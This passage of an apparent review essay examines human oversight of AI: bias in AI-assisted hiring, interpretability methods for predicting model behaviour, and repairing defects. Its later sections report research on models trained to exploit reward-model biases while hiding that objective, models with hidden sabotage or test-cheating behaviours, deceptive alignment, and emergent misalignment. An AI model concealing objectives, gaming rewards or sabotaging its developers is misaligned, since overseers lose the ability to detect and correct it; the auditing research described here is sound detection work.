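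These people did not necessarily make bad decisions. They had to pick an odd number from four equally qualified candidates, so they had to favour one race in every scenario, and the recommendation gave them a way to break the tie. A shortlist of two white men and one Black man is defensible by itself. The unfairness comes from favouring the same race every time, and each participant saw only one scenario at each level of bias. A reviewer in that position has almost no evidence of unfairness, however carefully she reads the CVs.

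This may also be why adherence was so much higher than in the Commission's experiment, where the applicants in a pair differed visibly and the professionals had their own preferences, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The American set-up is probably more realistic for firms that use AI to choose among many similar applicants.

Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more favourable to people. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works at the Danish company Jobindex, compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, an AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer lists. Kaya had to compare whole lists to find the difference. But the recruiters who made their own lists were searching for candidates rather than approving an AI's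 suggestions, so the result is a stronger reason to let people do more of the selecting than to expect them to correct a selection the AI has already made.

### Does it help to know that the system is biased?

Many of the professionals in the Commission's experiment had some general knowledge of the AI they used. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality, but these users still followed it as much as others followed the fair AI. Similarly, participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who thought the recommendations were poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

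These results are less damaging to Wojdyło's argument than they look. The professionals knew the AI's parameters but could not change them. They could only decide how far to trust each recommendation, and knowing that a model favours men does not show whether a particular man is the better applicant. An overseer of the kind Wojdyło describes would use the same knowledge to have gender removed from the model.

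A general warning can make people check more without making them choose better. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment in Austria by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 93 people, nearly all students, picked the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated them. They did this for two jobs. Each time the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Some participants received only basic instructions, some a warning that such systems make errors, and some a reminder that they were legally responsible for the decision.

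In the first task, people who had read the warning opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight for those with basic instructions. But they did not pick significantly more of the right applicants (4.4 of five, compared with 4.1), and in the second task they did very slightly worse. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choosing. People who checked more tended to choose better, whatever their instructions. Average scores were above four out of five, which left little room for improvement, and a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

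Kupfer and colleagues also varied how far the dashboard aggregated its data on each applicant. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single percentage spent less time on the overview, 106 seconds against 181 in the first task, but chose equally well. This was not a comparison between cases and trends, because both groups judged one applicant at a time. Nobody saw statistics about the dashboard's ratings over many applicants, which might have revealed that it consistently failed to recognise that title.

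In another experiment, reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from altered criminal records. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias, shown as they decided.

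The difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. This drop may not reflect a real improvement, because differences due to chance shrink as people make more decisions. Someone who is right about three of four Black candidates and two of four white ones has a difference of 25 points, which could easily be luck. If people are right 60% of the time for both races, the participants' overall average, chance alone produces average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The reported differences are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the closeness of the reported differences to those expected by chance gives strong reason to doubt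 the improvement.

The share of participants' parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63% with the chart, which is harder to explain in this way. But their overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and they agreed with the AI about as often as they did without the chart. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, and identified the direction of the displayed bias only 60% of the time.

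To control what people saw, the researchers used random charts and made the recommendations right only half the time. The study therefore could not have shown that people make good use of true information about a model. A better test of oversight would use a real defect, an accurate description of it, and the same number of decisions in each condition.

### Correcting the model and catching its mistakes

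Older experiments suggest that knowing how a system reasons helps people more when they can change the system. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Todd Kulesza and colleagues taught people how a music recommender chose songs and then let them adjust it. The participants whose understanding improved most were significantly more likely to get it working to their satisfaction. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* (2015), Kulesza and colleagues tested a program that sorted messages by topic, explained its reasoning and let users change how much weight it gave particular words. Its users understood it 52% better than users of a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

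These systems were simple by today's standards, and users could alter them directly. Nobody can correct a large neural network by moving a slider for each word. The second program also explained individual classifications, so its users had more than general knowledge of how it worked. Still, these experiments come closest to Wojdyło's overseer, because people used their understanding of a method to change later outputs.

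Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see exactly how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. People could more easily predict the output of a transparent model with few inputs. But transparency did not help them decide when to follow the model, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

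The findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Kulesza's participants were repairing a system, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh's were judging one price at a time and could not change the model. Someone can know how much a model adds to the price for each bathroom and still fail to notice that an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is unusual. Later research has not shown that explanations reliably help. Daish and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate.

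### Giving the two jobs to different people

If repairing a system and catching its bad outputs require different knowledge, it may be a mistake to expect one overseer to do both. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers halt or change single outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers review many outputs over days or weeks and have the system recalibrated, redesigned or retrained to prevent future harm. Compliance overseers make sure the organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations. The proposal came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

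Their hiring example shows how the layers would work. An AI transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
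| Systemic | A technician | Benchmarks and differences in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether they are fairness problems, stop the scoring and suggest solutions |

The reasons for using different people are practical. The hiring manager knows how to judge an applicant but may not know how to interpret a fairness metric, and the reverse is true of the technician. A warning about a bad transcript is also useful to the manager only before she rejects the applicant, whereas the technician has to wait for enough applicants to see a difference between groups.

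Reviewing single outputs and watching the whole system also require different powers. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if she can change the relevant part of the situation, knows enough about it, is in control of her own actions and has intentions that fit the role. The hiring manager and the technician each meet these conditions for only one of the two jobs. The manager may know that an applicant's transcript is nonsense but have no power to repair the transcription, while the technician can have it repaired but may never hear about that applicant.

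This makes communication between the layers essential. If the manager reports ten bad scores instead of quietly ignoring them, the technician can look for a common cause; otherwise the defect remains for everyone whose manager is less careful. Gaube and colleagues treat the layers as roles that one person may combine. They also warn that dividing the work can leave nobody feeling responsible. When they filled in their own template for the hiring example, they found this risk for two of the overseers.

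The systemic layer closely resembles the oversight that Wojdyło thinks may be enough for correcting a system's later outputs. Gaube and colleagues would add the real-time layer to prevent harm in the meantime. Their framework is a design based on earlier research. They tried it out by describing four uses of AI, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, but did not measure whether organisations that adopt it catch more errors. They also acknowledge that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, which could affect someone watching a dashboard as much as someone approving files.

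### The experiment that is missing

The experiments on AI don't settle whether people oversee better by reviewing single outputs or by watching the whole. Case-by-case reviewers did badly in several of them, but those experiments had no comparison group watching the overall figures. Such a group might have done better, or might have been misled by a reassuring average.

Psychologists have studied a similar question about discrimination by people. In *Cognitive Biases in the Perception of Discrimination* (1986), Faye Crosby and colleagues gave participants information about men's and women's pay in an imaginary company. Those who saw it in aggregate perceived more discrimination than those who saw it case by case. This result supports watching the whole, at least for a defect spread over many decisions. However, an overseer of an AI system has to choose the right comparison herself, which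 the researchers had already done for their participants.

To test this directly for AI, researchers could give two groups the same 400 pay decisions. One group would read them individually, and the other would see rates and averages and could choose which employees to compare. Some participants would get a system that slightly underpays all women, some a system that refuses every employee returning from leave, and some a fair system, so that researchers could count false alarms. The researchers would need to record separately whether participants notice the defect, find its cause, choose a repair that works, and identify the employees already harmed.

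## Can knowing a model's internal mechanism predict outputs nobody has checked?

Researchers can sometimes predict how a neural network will treat unfamiliar inputs by studying how it processes familiar ones internally. The clearest examples come from very small models. In a language model with eight billion parameters, knowing part of the mechanism has helped predict which answers will be wrong. But nobody can yet use a large model's mechanism to predict what it will do on every input.

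This matters for Wojdyło's claim because trends describe outputs that a system has already produced. Suppose the firm takes over a rival and puts its 300 staff, all on short contracts, through the pay system. The past figures include nobody like them, and by the time a trend appeared, the 300 decisions would have gone out. If the overseer knew that the system refuses a rise to anyone whose contract began less than a year ago, she could predict the refusals and have the rule changed first. In ordinary software, an engineer could find that rule by reading the code, but a neural network has no such line of code, so someone has to work out the rule from the network itself.

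### Looking inside a network

After training, a network's weights stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output are its internal representations of that input. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a series of short pieces called tokens. Transformers contain attention heads, which determine how much the representation of each token draws on those of earlier tokens. In "The nurse said she was tired", for example, a head might draw heavily on "nurse" when the model processes "she".

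A researcher can record this pattern, but that does not show whether it affects the output. To find out, she can, for instance, make the head attend equally to every earlier word and check whether the output changes. This is a form of ablation, which means disabling part of a network.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to close one that is already open, so it accepts "(())" but rejects "))((". Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get them all right by following either one.

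All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, where the two rules disagree. Of the 270 models, 66 followed the counting rule exactly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. These 18 models could not have relied on this shortcut for the familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong, so its effect was not visible until the inputs changed.

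An overseer who knew only the accuracy figures could not have told these models apart. Li and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, using only familiar strings. Some heads distinguished positions where the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones, such as the third bracket in "())". The nesting rule forbids such positions, while the counting rule only compares the totals. They called a head hierarchical if it made this distinction in at least 80% of the relevant strings, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

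Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the prediction was right for 96% of the models that had a hierarchical head. But only 68% of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had one. Finding the head was therefore strong evidence for the nesting rule, while failing to find it was much weaker evidence against it.

Training settings, such as the number of layers, sometimes predicted better than the hierarchical heads. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On held-back models with combinations of settings the researchers had already seen, the settings alone scored 0.95 and the heads scored 0.85. The heads were more useful when the combination of settings was also new, scoring 0.73 while the settings scored 0.54.

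The second task gave weaker results. In it, 79 larger transformers turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does". Of the models with a head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule. The published figures imply that about 67% of all the models mostly followed that rule, as did about 40% of those without the head. The head was informative, but an overseer who relied on it to predict which rule a model followed would often have been wrong.

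### A sign that is not a cause

An attention pattern can predict which rule a model follows without helping the model apply it. Li and colleagues tested for this by making every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly and running the unfamiliar strings again. If the hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, the models should then have followed it less often.

That happened in models with one type of hierarchical head, which always attends more to the positions that break the nesting rule. Models with a second type, which changes its focus depending on how the string ends, followed the nesting rule more often after the intervention. These heads had therefore interfered with the rule, even though they indicated its presence. The researchers suggest that the heads are a by-product of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the question task,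 disabling the heads made almost no difference.

A falling barometer predicts a storm in the same way, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Before a model produces a bad output, an overseer can learn from such a sign that the model needs correcting, but not which part to change. Li and colleagues regard their result as proof that a sign can predict an output without causing it, not that this is generally the case.

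The overseer also has to learn what the sign means. The researchers learned this by training hundreds of models and testing them on strings where they knew what each rule would output. A firm with one pay system has no other models to compare it with, and may not know which rules the system could have learned. The method may also be harder to apply to larger models, where a single head tends to matter less.

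### Predicting which answers will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied one model at a time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted which of its answers would be correct. They found that the most dependable signs of a correct answer were the ones the model actually uses. This does not contradict the bracket experiment, where the prediction was about something different.

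In one of their tasks, the model must decide whether a price is between two others, for example whether $7.50 is between $5 and $10. A simple account of how it does this has two intermediate steps, checking that the price is above the lower limit and that it is below the upper one. To find where the model represents a step, researchers copy part of its internal representation from one run into another. If the account is right, copying the part for "above the lower limit" from a run where this is true into one where it is false should change the answer from no to yes.

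Once researchers know where a model represents a step of its computation, they can judge a new answer in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, they copy the step's representation from the new run into runs on questions the model has already answered correctly. If those runs do not then produce the answers the step should lead to, the model probably did not compute the step properly, and its new answer is suspect. In value probing, they train a simple classifier to read the step's value from the representation, and they suspect the answer if the classifier finds no clear value. Value probing takes less computation but was usually less accurate.

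Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't require knowing the mechanism. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a classifier, or probe, on the representation of the question's last token, regardless of that token's role. The scores below are for the price task, before and after a change in how prices were written, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

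| Method | Familiar format | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar questions but little better than guessing after the change, so an overseer who chose a method by its past performance would have chosen badly. The five tasks also covered sentences about people, factual recall, exam questions and following an instruction. Across all five, the researchers tested ten changes of this kind, and counterfactual simulation did best in eight.

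These differences would affect how many answers an overseer has to read. With the changed currency format, the model answered 91% of the questions correctly, so 1,000 answers would include about 90 errors. To catch 72 of them, she would have to read about 300 answers if she used counterfactual simulation to choose them, and about 660 if she used the model's own probabilities. These estimates assume that the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread.

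The method still requires software to run every input through the model several times, so it is an automated check on each output, not a prediction from general knowledge alone. It also depends on how much of the mechanism is known. On ordinary exam questions, which range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, it scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's own probability. A pay system would be harder still, since there are no agreed steps for working out a fair rise.

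Internal representations can also show influences missing from a model's written reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and Boppana (2026) removed influential sources from the prompts of language models trained to make forecasts. The forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. Probes of the models' internals predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases.

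Sometimes behaviour alone is enough to predict new behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes predicting decisions the researchers had held back from models' answers to questions about probability. The answers and decisions were more consistent with each other in more capable models. If a model is this consistent, an overseer may not need to know its mechanism. But she would have to know that it stays consistent on unfamiliar inputs, and the bracket models with the hidden shortcut did not.

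### What a guarantee over all inputs would take

None of these methods guarantees anything about an input that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to provide such a guarantee for 151 tiny transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These models have 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Running every input proves a model's accuracy without anyone understanding how it works, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this.

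To shorten the proof, the researchers used what they knew of the mechanism. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers also proved that if such a model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it is right on the more varied inputs made from those numbers, so they had to check only the simple ones. To get even shorter proofs, they used more of the mechanism and replaced parts of the calculation with approximations.

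| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple inputs | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use most of the mechanism and approximate | 70.2% | 2 million |

The models were equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. A fuller explanation can recover some of the loss. The proof in the last row used the fact that some parts of the calculation hardly vary. Without that, it would have guaranteed only 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also found stronger guarantees when the approximations were closer to what the model really does.

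A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows for nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the possible inputs, without identifying any of them. The model actually gave about 13,000. Much of this gap comes from small errors that nobody can explain. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of plus or minus one unit. If the errors are random and independent, their sum will typically be about √100, or 10 units. If nobody can show that they are independent, the proof has to allow for a total error of 100 units. The gap can grow much faster when the parts multiply one another's results, and in one case the researchers' upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

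Later work has extended the approach but has not overcome this difficulty. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and others in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. It also shows how to construct proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's representations at many layers into separate features. In principle, this would save researchers from writing a new proof by hand for every model. But the proof treats features as acting separately, so it counts every interaction between them as an error. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

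*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents another way to find mechanisms with provable guarantees, this time over continuous ranges of inputs. The method relies on verification software that is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

### When an explanation stops working

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to produce it. An overseer who relies on such an explanation has to know which inputs it covers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used in the search with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. An explanation can also match the model on the data studied and fail on other data. If engineers studied only sales staff to learn how the pay system treats career breaks, their explanation might not hold for warehouse staff.

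Some apparent failures may be due to chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a prompt also works on another. The researchers first measured how much their estimates could vary through sampling alone, and they counted a circuit as failing only if its shortfall was larger than that. With 200 prompts per version, this allowance was typically 5.6 percentage points.

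A part of a network can also behave differently on different inputs. In the bracket models, a quarter of the heads whose focus depended on the string's ending stopped behaving that way on unfamiliar strings. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar data. An engineer could therefore be wrong to conclude that a part is unimportant because disabling it changed nothing.

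Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. About a third of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no detectable hierarchical head, and earlier research had shown that a transformer can balance brackets with uniform attention. An overseer who finds that a model lacks a harmful mechanism has not ruled out the harmful behaviour, since another mechanism may cause it.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that explanations can extend to new data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes 2024 work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that features found using only text also responded to images. One feature responded to abstract discussion of security vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. This raises the hope that researchers could find a dangerous feature in discussions of the danger and then recognise it in action, but the paper calls the observations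 "very preliminary". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge. It suggests measuring whether a model processes an input the same way internally after changes that should not matter.

### Is partial understanding enough?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. Some take the ambitious view that they should aim to understand the whole mechanism. Others take the pragmatic view that a partial explanation is worth having if it helps with a practical task, as it did in predicting which answers would be wrong. Li and colleagues similarly argue that flagging unusual cases could improve decisions about using a model, even without perfect prediction.

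The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how far the ambitious project has to go. The center, which works on the theory of AI safety, studied tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It counts a network as explained only if someone can deduce from its structure how well it performs. One network with ten parameters makes about one mistake in 13,000, and the researchers derived that rate from its weights. The largest network they think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

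Researchers studying a network with 432 parameters can say roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number seen up to a certain point. But they cannot yet use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as they could by random testing with the same amount of computing. They would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

Their partial understanding was still useful. They extended the idea behind those five neurons to build a slightly larger network by hand, which is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. This supports both Wojdyło's argument and the pragmatic view, because someone who wants better outputs in future may need to understand only part of the old system.

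Showing that a model contains no harmful mechanism takes a more complete understanding of the model than finding one does. If engineers find a part of the pay system that marks down people returning from leave, they know it exists, even if they understand little of the rest. To show that no such part exists, they have to account for everywhere it could be. Even if they have explained 99% of the network, such a part could still be in the other 1%, and it might do nothing on the inputs they have tested.

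Researchers may not need to understand every detail of the mechanism. Compact proofs give a guarantee from a partial explanation by bounding how much damage the unexplained parts could do. But those bounds are loose, and the most serious failures may be very rare. A proof that a model is right at least 95% of the time cannot rule out a disaster that happens once in a million runs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a model's structure might help with such rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which has a probability of one in a million. If the structure shows that they are independent, the probability of all three is

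(10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸

Researchers could estimate the three probabilities with about three million samples, whereas estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸. But a small gap in an explanation can cause a large error in the estimate for a rare event. If some mechanism the researchers had missed always triggered the three conditions together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than their estimate.

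The Alignment Research Center has made progress with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate such a network's average output from its weights, without running it. In some tests this took less than a hundredth of the computation that testing on random inputs needed for the same accuracy. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events account for most of the losses.

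The larger hope is to detect deceptive alignment during training, in which a model temporarily behaves well while pursuing aims its developers do not want. Good estimates of this kind might reveal it even if every output in training looked harmless. However, the current method works only because the weights are random. Training creates structure that the method does not track, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that the method will have no practical use until it can track that structure.

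Success might not give a human overseer much understanding either. The Alignment Research Center expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, so an algorithm would have to analyze it. The overseer would learn how likely a bad output is without learning how the model works. The estimate would cover outputs the system has not yet produced, but she would have to trust the algorithm that calculated it.

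### Tests on frontier models

There is little evidence yet on whether these methods work for the most capable models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition to find out. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as rephrasing the problem or adding irrelevant information. They must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions.

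Ordinary test scores can hide this weakness. In examples the organisers selected, rephrasing one problem reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe of its internal representations predicted correctly 58% of the time (±7.5 points), which is not clearly better than guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points). These methods are baselines for entrants to beat, so their results do not show how well the best methods could do.

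The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* has a main track with no limit on model size and another for models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The models come from entries to an earlier mathematics contest, where the eight-billion-parameter model ranked in the top three. Good results might therefore not carry over to the much larger models that leading companies sell. The rules also let entrants use a model's output probabilities as well as its internals, so a winning entry would not necessarily show that knowing the mechanism helps. The organisers planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026, but it does not appear to be public yet.

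## Can knowing the cause of a defect remove it from future outputs?

Engineers who know what causes a defect in a model can often remove most of it from later outputs without reading each one. In some experiments on language models, repairs of this kind reduced bad behaviour by more than 90%. But several repairs also changed behaviour the engineers had not meant to change, and some defects came back after more training or in response to an unusual prompt. They could discover these problems only by sampling outputs after the repair.

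### The steps of a repair

Suppose an overseer notices that the pay system refuses a rise to nearly everyone who has just returned from parental leave. She suspects that it treats a gap in service as a sign of poor performance. To test this, she fills in the gap in the records of 50 refused employees, changes nothing else and runs the system again. If 40 of them now get a rise, the gap is at least part of the cause. If only two do, she needs another explanation.

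The provider then changes something that will affect later runs, such as the training data, the training objective, the model's instructions or part of the network. The overseer tests the repaired system on employees whose records were not used to find the fault. She checks whether returning staff now get rises at the normal rate, and whether the system has become worse for anyone else.

She therefore has to look at outputs to notice the pattern, test the cause and test the repair. A sample is enough each time, although a rare fault needs a large one. She shouldn't skip testing the cause, because a sign of a fault isn't always its cause, as the bracket experiment showed.

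An overseer can sometimes do without the cause, as OpenAI did when it ended GPT-4o's sycophancy by restoring the previous version.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden defect in a language model. Researchers trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

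*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats it on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models had 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The replicated model quoted the populations of countries and recommended films without being asked. It also exploited the biases that the researchers had left out of the further training, so it had learned a general aim and not only a list of habits.

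An overseer who saw only the film recommendations could train the model to stop making them, but the other habits would remain. Finding the common cause would let her address all the habits together.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. The unsuccessful team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, while the others could also study its weights and training data. This suggests that the additional access helped, but only one team lacked it, so the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

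Anthropic later repeated the exercise with AI agents as the investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often became fixed on an early idea. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to success. However, the developers had used the same exercise to improve the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

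The replicated model was harder to question because it had been trained to conceal its objective and almost never revealed it, even when the questioner already knew it. The researchers found an internal feature that became active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers were unsure whether an auditor would have understood its significance.

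### Which tools find hidden behaviours?

AuditBench is a larger test of such tools. It has 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained four versions of a model for each behaviour, making 56 in all. They varied how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned to conceal it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

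The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. This tool had a second model write many varied texts for the target model to continue, then gave the agent all the continuations. It needs no knowledge of the target model's internals, and it produces a more useful sample of outputs than the agent usually collected by itself.

Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training in concealment. In one case, an internal feature pointed to programming-competition problems, a good clue that the model cheated on tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

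These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier exercise, but the investigators had different resources. The AuditBench agents could not search the training data, and they used a general-purpose tool to identify features, whereas researchers in the earlier exercise had trained theirs on the same invented documents as the model. For now, when an overseer doesn't know what she is looking for, a good sample of outputs seems a better place to start than the model's internals.

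The closest evidence about current practice is a January 2026 test of Anthropic's pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. These three models were not trained to hide their aims, so the test does not show that the audit would catch a model that hides them.

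### Removing information that a classifier should ignore

Once people have found the cause of a defect inside a model, they can try to remove that cause directly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this with a classifier built on a small language model with 70 million parameters. The classifier labeled short biographies as describing either a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every answer right by using gender.

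The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal representations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most strongly. The researchers found 67 features that influenced the classifier's answers and judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 features to zero, a method they call SHIFT, and then retrained the classifier on the same skewed data.

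They tested each version on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a 50% match with gender means the answers no longer depend on it.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Match with gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
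| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Internal knowledge clearly helped here, because the researchers removed most of the bias without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. But judging by the last row, ordinary training works about as well if an employer can get balanced data. Someone also had to decide that gender should not count, since that could not be determined from the features.

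The result depended on having features that people could interpret. The researchers could not interpret the individual neurons in the same model. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons most responsible for the reliance on gender, disabling them raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

A narrow fault in training can produce much broader faults in behaviour. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It is a good test of repair because the harmful answers have little obvious connection with the training data.

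In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to measure the average activity of 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most.

An increase alone did not show that a feature caused the bad answers, so the researchers tested each one by steering, or changing the model's internal representations while it runs. They added the feature to the original model to see whether its answers became misaligned, and subtracted the strongest candidates from the misaligned models to see whether their answers improved. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, to avoid mistaking damage for repair. Ten features remained after these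 tests. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", was usually most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

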